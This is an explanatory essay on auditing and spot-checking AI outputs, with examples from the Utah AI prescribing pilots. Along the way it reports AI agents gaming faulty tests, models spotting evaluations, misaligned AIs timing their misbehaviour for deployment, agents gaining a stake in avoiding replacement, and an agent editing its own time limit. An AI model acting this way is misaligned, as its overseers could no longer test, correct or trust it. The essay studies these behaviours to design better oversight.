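Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing at least a set share of audits without regard to the ratings. Suppose the input has four parts, each with a true rating of 0.5, and the verifier can check one. Honest ratings lose 0.083 on average, while ratings of 0 lose 0.333 multiplied by the share of audits chosen this way, so honest ratings lose less if that share is above 25 per cent. If each part would change the answer nine times in ten, a share of 3.6 per cent is enough, because honest ratings lose less to chance and ratings of 0 are further from the truth. In their calculations with a simulated agent that always maximised its score, a share of 10 per cent made about 98 per cent of its ratings honest.

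A further experiment used five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models were told to choose from a list of possible ratings so as to maximise their expected reward. When the list included the expected reward for each choice, they nearly always rated everything 0 under the flawed rule and nearly always chose the honest ratings when audits ignored the ratings. When they had to work out the rewards themselves from a description of the rule, they chose the honest ratings much less often.

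The models therefore followed stated incentives far more than incentives they had to infer. Even their response to stated incentives is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown. A model can do that by comparing numbers, even if the points don't affect its behaviour in any other setting. In a longer game with feedback after each round, behaviour shifted in the predicted direction, most clearly in the two strongest models. More capable models may come to exploit a flawed audit rule without anyone spelling out the incentives.

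Just mentioning rewards in a prompt may do nothing. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), such wording had no detectable effect on success in 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks. A vague promise of a bonus meets none of the three conditions that Su argues a real incentive has to meet: the principal can set the incentive and the agent can observe it before acting, it depends on verified results, and it changes what the agent can do or what the agent receives.

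Su also found that a policy for allocating computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. That result supports giving hard tasks more resources, but it provides little evidence about motivation, because extra resources can help an agent that has no interest in earning them.

Learning about someone else's penalty has a limited effect too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were instructed not to rig the program to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

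In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. A different agent then saw each cheat and its verdict in the record, and 59 of these 172 agents still cheated. In another experiment, 96 per cent of agents cheated when the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate reduced this to 68 per cent.

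The notice deterred some agents, but about two thirds still cheated. It did not include a warning that they would face the same penalty, and their weights stayed fixed throughout, so none of them learned from being penalized. The record also showed them a method that worked. A principal who displays caught cheats as a warning may therefore teach other agents how to cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected work from the record would help.

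Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a cheat that had been accepted, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though it had seen no penalty. The choice of model thus made a bigger difference than learning of a penalty did.

### A misaligned model that wants deployment

So far the model's aims have been whatever its training or instructions gave it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that it prefers to do something other than what the principal wants. The principal can't fine the AI or restrict what it does once deployed. Her only sanction is to withhold deployment, and she can test the AI before deciding.

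If the AI can tell a test from the real task, it will behave well in every test and do as it likes afterwards, which makes the tests worthless. But a developer, unlike an employer, can run the same model repeatedly, with no memory of earlier runs, on tests that look just like the real task. The AI then has to choose without knowing whether its choice has real effects.

Chen and colleagues use these payoffs:

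| Outcome | Principal | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment, and the AI does what the principal wants | *G* | −1 |
| Deployment, and the AI does what it prefers | −1 | *R* |

Let γ be the probability that the AI behaves well. It has to be the same in every test and in the real task, since the AI can't tell them apart. A misaligned AI gains from deployment only if

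(1 − γ) × *R* − γ ≥ 0, so γ ≤ *R* / (*R* + 1)

The principal gains from deploying an AI that she knows to be misaligned only if

γ × *G* − (1 − γ) ≥ 0, so γ ≥ 1 / (*G* + 1)

Both can gain only if the first limit is above the second, which means that *R* × *G* must be greater than 1. Suppose *R* is 9, so the AI will accept behaving well up to 90 per cent of the time. If the harm from bad behaviour is ten times the benefit from good behaviour, *G* is 0.1, and the principal needs good behaviour at least 90.9 per cent of the time. No rate suits both, so the best she can do is keep misaligned AIs out, which Chen and colleagues call screening. If the harm and the benefit are equal, *G* is 1, and she needs good behaviour only half the time. She may then gain by deploying even a misaligned AI if she can make it behave well often enough, which they call disciplining.

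To screen, the principal runs *N* tests and deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. A misaligned AI passes with probability γ<sup>*N*</sup>, so its expected payoff is

γ<sup>*N*</sup> × [*R* − (*R* + 1) × γ]

This is highest when

γ = *N* / (*N* + 1) × *R* / (*R* + 1)

With *R* at 9, the results are as follows.

| Number of tests | How often a misaligned AI behaves well | Chance that it passes every test |
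|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

Adding tests makes the AI more likely to behave well in each run, because any given run is less likely to be the real task. But that probability never exceeds 90 per cent. An AI that always behaved well would be deployed only to do something it dislikes, so it has to risk misbehaving sometimes. With enough tests, it will almost certainly misbehave in at least one and be detected.

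Now let *G* be 1, and suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned. Perfect screening gives the principal 0.8 on average. She can do better by running many tests and deploying any AI that behaves well in slightly under 90 per cent of them. A misaligned AI will behave just well enough to pass, and because it can't recognise the real task, it will do the same there. The principal's average payoff approaches

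0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.96

Disciplining works only if the deployer can commit to the rule. If a misaligned AI behaves well enough under the rule, she gains by deploying it even when it fails the tests. An AI that foresees this has no reason to behave well, so without commitment she can get no more than 0.8. Screening doesn't have this problem, because when she wants to keep misaligned AIs out, she has every reason not to deploy an AI that fails a test.

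A less hostile AI is easier to control. Suppose it still values getting its own way at 9, but values deployment with good behaviour at 1 instead of −1. With eight or more indistinguishable tests, its best choice is to behave well every time. Withholding deployment then works as an ordinary penalty, because the AI would rather be deployed and behave well than not be deployed.

The assumption that tests look exactly like real tasks is hard to satisfy. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works when the AI sees clues, provided that every clue can also appear in a test and there are enough tests. The number needed can be large. Suppose a detail appears in every real task but in only one test in 100. An AI that misbehaves only when it sees the detail will pass ten tests about nine times in ten, and 300 tests about one time in 20. If the detail never appears in a test, no number of tests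 will catch the AI.

Some models already notice when someone is testing them. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models, including GPT-5.5, treated a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a test and chose what they thought the evaluator wanted to see. These hand-picked examples don't show how often this happens.

A principal who can't erase an AI's memory could choose the number of tests at random, so that the AI can't be sure whether it is still being tested. But she would then sometimes have to deploy an AI that she still distrusts, knowing that a misaligned one would misbehave. Chen and colleagues show that she gains nothing from the tests unless she can commit in advance to doing this.

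The approach also requires tasks that the principal can simulate convincingly and judge accurately. Writing a mathematical proof fits well, but running a company for a year does not, because she would have to simulate the company and then decide whether the AI had run it properly.

### Whether an AI system has anything to lose

Audits can deter an AI that has no money, career or fear of punishment, because the deterrence condition requires only that behaviour changes when its expected consequences change. Training produces this change in behaviour directly in the models that Wang and colleagues studied, and it left o3 sensitive to what the model predicted a grader would reward.

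The objection applies more strongly to a trained model with fixed weights, because a developer can't assume that announcing a penalty will affect the model's behaviour. She can test this by varying the stated penalty or audit rate and measuring whether behaviour changes. If it doesn't, she should treat *L* as zero for that model and expect no deterrence. She can still use audits to correct the outputs they cover and to decide when to stop using the model.

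Su proposes giving long-running agents something to lose. An agent would keep its memory, accounts and work record, and its future resources would depend on verified results. The designer could then set the agent's continuation value. Much of Su's evidence comes from simulated agents built to respond to incentives, so it doesn't establish that real models would. If the proposal did work, an agent that stood to lose something when replaced would have reason to work well, but also to hide failures and avoid replacement. Su acknowledges that the design must limit incentives for self-preservation. A principal who relies on being able to switch the agent off may be better off with an agent that has less reason to stay on, even if that weakens deterrence.

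Replacement may also be a weak threat to an AI that cares more about what happens in the world than about its own survival. Chen and colleagues note that the threat may do less to discipline a misaligned AI that expects the principal to deploy another AI with similar goals after it fails. A developer who trains the successor in the same way could create that expectation.

A principal who buys AI services usually can't retrain the model or control its memory, so the only party she can penalise is the provider. The provider has money to lose, and it decides how to train the model and when to withdraw it. If a failed audit costs enough, the provider has a reason to make those decisions carefully, even if no penalty would influence the model itself.

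## How to spot-check AI outputs when full review costs too much

Checks can correct an AI system's mistakes even if no penalty would change its behaviour. A principal who cannot afford to review everything can therefore start by working out which checks are worth their cost for the corrections alone, and then add any other benefits.

### Which outputs to check

Suppose the editor now has an AI system check the quotations, and pays a person 3 to go over each note she selects. A note is faulty if it approves a misquotation. A check is worth its cost, on average, if

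fault rate × *d* × harm > *c*

where the harm is what an uncaught fault would cost her. If one note in 100 is faulty and a check finds 80 per cent of faults, the break-even point is a harm of 375. In a book about a living politician, a misquotation might cost the publisher 500, so a check saves 4 and is worth making. In an ordinary history book it might cost 200. A check then saves only 1.60, and the editor should skip it.

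The most common faults are not necessarily the ones to look for. If one note in ten contains a formatting error that causes harm of 20, a check again saves only 1.60.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a fuller version of this rule, in which a person who catches an error has to redo the task and may get it wrong too. If redoing a note costs 20 and works three times in four, a check on the politician's book saves

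0.01 × 0.8 × (0.75 × 500 − 20) = 2.84

and no longer pays. False alarms push the same way. If a check condemns one sound note in 20, and it costs 10 to establish that nothing was wrong, each check costs about 0.50 more.

### What else a check is worth

If the AI system's provider loses money over faulty notes, checks may also improve the notes that nobody checks. Say the editor receives 10,000 notes on ordinary books and checks 500 at random. If this leads the provider to use a better model, and the fault rate falls from 1 to 0.9 per cent, ten fewer notes are faulty. That saves 2,000, or 4 for each of the 500 checks. Each check also saves 1.44 through correction, for a total of 5.44, so checks that did not pay for themselves before are now worthwhile.

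She should count the 4 only if she has evidence for it. She would have to check roughly 150,000 notes at each of two announced audit rates to reliably detect a fall from 1 to 0.9 per cent. With a sample of ordinary size, she could detect only a much larger effect.

She can also use checks to decide when to stop using the system. Suppose each AI note saves her 10 compared with paying a contractor, and each faulty note does 200 of harm. At a fault rate of 1 per cent, she makes a net gain of 8 a note on average. But there is a 2 per cent chance that the latest software update has raised the fault rate to 20 per cent, in which case she loses an average of 30 a note.

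She checks 20 notes after the update and stops using the system if two or more fail. This rule stops a broken system 85 per cent of the time and a working one about 1 per cent of the time. Over the next 1,000 notes, the expected benefit is about

0.02 × 0.85 × 30,000 − 0.98 × 0.011 × 8,000 = 424

or 21 per check, although the same checks save only about 2 each through correction. If the system passes, the chance that it is broken falls to 0.3 per cent, and another 20 checks would be worth much less. She should therefore check heavily after every change to the system and ease off in between.

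### What a clean sample shows

The check-or-skip rule needs a fault rate, which the editor can estimate by checking notes at random. If one note in 100 were faulty, the chance of finding no fault in 300 perfect checks would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or just under 5 per cent. So if 300 checks do find nothing, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. A handy approximation for *n* clean checks is

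upper limit on the fault rate = 3 / (*n* × *d*)

If the reviewer detects 80 per cent of faults, the limit rises to 1.25 per cent, because some outputs that passed may contain faults the reviewer missed. The limit rises further if the reviewer finds a few faults.

| Faults found in 300 checks | Upper limit if checks find every fault | Upper limit if checks find 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.25% |
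| 1 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 4.3% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of notes. A publisher with 10 million notes needs the same 300 checks as one with 10,000 to get the same limit on its fault rate, so measurement costs large users little per note. But a fault rate of 1 per cent means 100,000 faulty notes for the larger publisher and 100 for the smaller one.

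The limit applies only to the kind of work the editor sampled. If she checked notes on history books, she has learned little about the quality of notes on poetry. She also has to start the count again when she switches to a new version of the model.

### Rare catastrophes and harm that cannot be undone

Sampling can't rule out very rare faults. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in a million outputs, 300 checks will come back clean 99.97 per cent of the time. If it produces a million outputs a day, it will make that mistake about once a day. To lower the upper limit on the fault rate to one in a million, the principal would need about 3 million clean checks if every check catches the fault, or 3.75 million if each check catches only 80 per cent of faults. At 3 per check, the 3 million checks would cost 9 million.

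The check-or-skip rule still applies to such faults if the principal has another way to guess how common they are. If a one-in-a-million mistake would do 10 million of harm, a check saves 8 on average, so she should check every output that could contain it rather than a sample, which would leave most of the danger in place.

Timing also matters, because a check after release averts only the harm that the principal can still prevent. If a fault in the politician's book does 500 of harm, but 200 of that occurs as soon as the book goes on sale, a later check saves 2.40 and is not worth making. A check before release saves the full 4, minus any loss from the delay. A later check cannot undo irreversible harm, such as when an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends money to a stranger.

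If the detection rate is 0.8, checking every output still misses one fault in five. For the worst harms, it is safer to limit what the system can do. Passi and Singh (2026) call this "steering" in *The Oversight Fallacy*. The user sets the agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts. For example, if an agent has no permission to delete files, reviewers don't need to check whether it deleted the wrong one.

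### Combining suspicion with chance

An editor can give every note some chance of being checked and suspicious notes a higher chance. A note might be suspicious because a second AI system disagrees with it, or because a search can't find the quotation. If she checked only at random, most of her checks would go to sound notes, but she still needs some random checks to find faults she doesn't suspect.

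| Group of notes | Notes | Chance of a check | Checks | Faults found | Each fault counts as | Weighted faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 500 | 100% | 500 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Slightly suspicious | 1,500 | 20% | 300 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| All others | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,200 | 74 | | 160 |

In the last group she checks one note in 20, so each fault she finds there stands for 20. The general formula is

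estimated fault rate = (sum of 1/*p* over the faults found) / (*d* × number of outputs)

where *p* is the chance that she would check the note in question. Here that gives 160 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 2 per cent. Without the weights, 74 faults in 1,200 checks would suggest a fault rate of 6.2 per cent, because she checked so many of the worst notes.

The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.2 to 2.8 per cent. About three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the two faults in the last group. To improve the estimate, she should check more of the notes that look fine. The random minimum can be low but not zero, and a very low one makes the estimate unstable. If she checked one unsuspicious note in 1,000, a single fault found there would add 1,000 to the weighted total.

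With a harm of 200, checking a very suspicious note saves 24 and checking a slightly suspicious one saves 8, so she would check every note in both groups if she had enough reviewers. The random checks on the remaining notes save 1 each and cost 3. She loses 800 on those 400 checks, but she learns what her suspicions miss. The random minimum also protects her against a system that has learned in training to stay just under a fixed threshold for suspicion.

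Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, prove that an estimate weighted in this way is reliable only if the system cannot tell which outputs the principal will check. The calculation for 300 clean checks also assumes that the editor chose that number in advance. If she looks at the results every day and stops when she likes them, she will be falsely reassured too often. Zhu and colleagues use a limit that stays valid however often she looks, but it requires more checks.

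### How well people catch faults

For most AI work, the detection rate depends on the reviewer's attention, which suffers when there is little to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task much like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did.

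An editor who tests her reviewers on a batch in which half the notes are faulty might therefore estimate *d* at 0.93 when it is closer to 0.7 in ordinary work. With a fault rate of 1 per cent and a harm of 400, she would calculate that a check saves 3.72 and is worth making, when it actually saves about 2.80 and is not.

More reliable AI may make this problem worse. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent. They don't measure the effect, but it is what we would expect from the luggage-style experiments.

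Huang and colleagues show how to estimate a detection rate from ordinary work records. Their data cover clinicians who diagnosed patients from chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI system's answers. They count a diagnosis as correct only if it matches the experts' on all 14 conditions. One clinician's results over 38 cases were as follows.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct cases |
|---|---|
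| Clinician alone | 17 |
| AI alone | 14 |
| Clinician with the AI's answers | 15 |

With the AI's help, the clinician worked about a third faster but got fewer cases right than when working alone. The AI made 24 errors, and the clinician's review reduced the total by one. The clinician gets only 45 per cent of cases right unaided, so some errors that the review detected would have stayed wrong after a second attempt. Accounting for this gives a detection rate of (1/24)/0.45, or about 9 per cent.

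One extra correct case is very little evidence, and the calculation assumes that the clinician never replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration of the method. Still, an organisation that keeps such records could run it over thousands of cases and might find that its reviewers catch far fewer errors than it had assumed.

Reviewers can miss faults when faults are rare or when they have little reason to look. Planting known faults among the real outputs partly remedies both problems. Airport screening systems do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The planted faults also show how many of them a reviewer finds.

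To raise the share of faulty notes in a batch of 1,000 from 1 to 10 per cent, the editor has to plant about 100 faulty ones. In Wolfe's experiment, volunteers missed 16 per cent of the tools when one picture in ten contained one. If the editor's reviewers respond in the same way, they will find 8.4 of the ten real faults on average, compared with 7 without the planted notes. The 100 extra checks cost 300, or about 214 for each additional real fault found, so on these figures planting notes is worthwhile if a missed fault does more harm than that.

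The planted faults also let her estimate the detection rate, *d*. If the reviewers find 84 of the 100 planted faults, *d* is probably between 0.75 and 0.91 for faults of that kind. It could be much lower for real faults that are subtler than any she thought to plant. She also has to make sure that every planted fault is removed before the book goes to print.

Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, published in 2007, suggest a variant that takes less work. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after these became rare again. The researchers concluded that rarity mostly makes people readier to answer that nothing is there, and does not make them worse at telling a target from the background. If so, a remedy that makes reviewers report more real faults will probably also cause more false alarms.

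Some faults don't show in the finished output. Passi and Singh recall that Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system for automating research, sometimes hit a time limit on its experiments. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster. A reviewer who saw only the results would have had no reason to object. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give reviewers records of how an agent reached its answer, and enough time, training and authority to act on what they find. These measures all raise *c*, so an organisation that follows this advice may have to make fewer checks and choose them better.

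### A prescribing pilot that loosens review in stages

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state authorised an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, at prices starting from $4.99 a month. A doctor can't review everything for long at that price, because if her time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5.

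*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the schedule. The last column below adds what each stage could show about serious errors if the doctors reviewed one prescription for every patient, missed nothing and found no serious errors.

| Stage | Patients | What the doctor does | Upper limit on the rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | 3% |
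| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | 0.5%, counting both stages |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

The order makes sense because the doctors can prevent harm while they know least about the system, and they give up that power once they have some evidence. But that evidence is likely to reveal only fairly common errors. If the system made a dangerous choice once in 10,000 prescriptions, there would be a 94 per cent chance that none of the first 600 patients received one.

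The pilot deals with rare disasters mainly by restricting what the system can do. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe acne. A patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it, so a review the next day still prevents much of the harm. Next-day review would be much harder to defend for a drug whose first dose could do permanent damage.

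Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, doctors might object to up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, and it matters a great deal whether they consider the choice dangerous or just prefer another cream. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote about that pilot that agreement rates alone do not establish that a system is safe for independent use.

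Results from that pilot show that agreement rates are hard to interpret. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that the system recommended in its first five months. In the other 9 per cent they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of all cases, so the second doctor overruled the first in about two thirds of the disputed cases. The apparent fault rate is therefore 9 per cent if the first doctor's judgement is final, or 3 per cent if either doctor's approval is enough.

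A second opinion on disputed cases alone can only lower the fault rate. To find the faults the first doctor missed, someone would also have to recheck a random share of the renewals she approved. The doctors in these results worked for Doctronic, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

The doctors also judged that the system was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. That may well help patients, but the earlier reviews would then cover only the old version, so the count of clean checks should start again.

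Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a larger first round of review for Doctronic than for Nolla, with doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no serious errors among the 1,250, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be about 0.24 per cent. Doctronic needs the larger sample because it renews about 190 drugs, and a problem with one of them might affect only a handful of those patients.

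The rule for loosening review should depend on results as well as patient numbers, for example by requiring 300 patients in a row without a serious error before a doctor stops approving prescriptions in advance. There should also be a rule for tightening review again. Suppose Nolla's system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week in the third stage, a doctor checks 50 of them, and daily review returns if she finds three faults in one week. If an update raises the fault rate from 1 to 5 per cent, and she detects 80 per cent of the faults in the prescriptions she checks, daily review will return after about three weeks on average. By then some 155 patients will have received a faulty prescription. At the normal fault rate of 1 per cent, a false alarm occurs about once in two and a half years.

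Utah has ways to respond to bad results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* provides for a monthly meeting with each company to review the cumulative data and decide whether to change the agreement. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla ends the company's permission after twelve months unless the state extends it. It also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, so the company has something to lose from harmful outputs even if the software does not.

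It helps to decide in advance what would end a pilot. Utah's medical licensing board learned of Doctronic's programme only after it went live, and in April called for its immediate suspension. State officials defended their vetting of the company's safety plan and later set up a working group with the board.

### Whether anyone will pay for enough checking

As AI output gets cheaper, checking it makes up more of the total cost. In the model Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience, falls much more slowly. They use the term "measurability gap" for the growing distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. They expect a drift towards a "Hollow Economy", full of output that only seems useful, if organisations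 deploy the unverified work anyway.

Spot-checks solve part of this problem. If the editor's 10,000 notes become 100,000 and she still makes 1,200 checks, she can estimate the fault rate about as well as before. But the checks cover 1.2 per cent of the notes instead of 12, and the number of faults that reach readers grows more than tenfold. The gap between the costs of production and verification may widen less where a machine can run a decisive test, as with some computer programs, because both costs can then fall together.

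The person responsible for checking may also have little reason to do it. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. She weighs her effort against her stake in success, which is smaller than her employer's. The choices compare as follows for a worker for whom the task takes 2 units of effort, using the payoffs in their main example.

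| How the worker does the task | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checked by someone good at finding errors | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who is good at finding errors will check the AI's work, and she and her employer both gain. If she is bad at it, checking isn't worth her time, so she lets the AI do the task without checking its work, and her employer would be better off if she had never had the AI. A slight improvement in the AI can take her from doing everything by hand to checking nothing.

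Better AI can therefore lower the quality of the work. In this example, a worker who is poor at checking does the task by hand until the AI succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. Above that she delegates without checking, which leaves her employer worse off than if she had done the task by hand until the AI succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues find that employers can shrink this range by rewarding verification when they can observe it, and that training workers to spot errors often helps more than training them to do the task faster. The workers in the model calculate perfectly, so the result doesn't depend on laziness or misplaced trust. Workers who overrate the AI make the problem worse.

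*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends the worry from one workplace to society. Each person may be right to skip a check when the effort outweighs the benefit to her, but if everyone does so, they lower the quality of the information they share. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma and argues for professional and institutional norms that commit people to checking.

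Firms are also tempted to skip checks when a fault harms outsiders. Suppose a fault costs the firm 200 and other people 300. A check that costs 3 saves the firm only 1.60 on average, so the firm skips it. The check is still worth making, because it saves 4 on average when everyone's losses are counted. If the firm were liable for all 500, it would check. Rules like Nolla's ban on disclaiming liability push firms toward bearing the full loss, at least up to the value of what they own.

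However, more checking by every firm at once is not always an improvement. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of a loss that hits every firm. No single firm can noticeably change that chance, so each ignores its own contribution.

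In one version of the model, firms can pay for verification, which weakens their agents' incentive to divert capacity. If all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, so the firms want more employees. The supply of workers is fixed, so wages rise and useful AI work earns less profit. Because the agents partly care about that profit, some of the diversion returns. Extra spending on verification may therefore fail to make people better off. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can make them better off, because it reduces diversion and the common risk without sacrificing useful production. In this model, firms left to themselves may therefore buy too much AI for the amount of checking they do.

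How much this matters depends on numbers nobody has measured. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied fairly little diversion and not much added danger from the common risk, but their pessimistic scenarios implied far larger losses.
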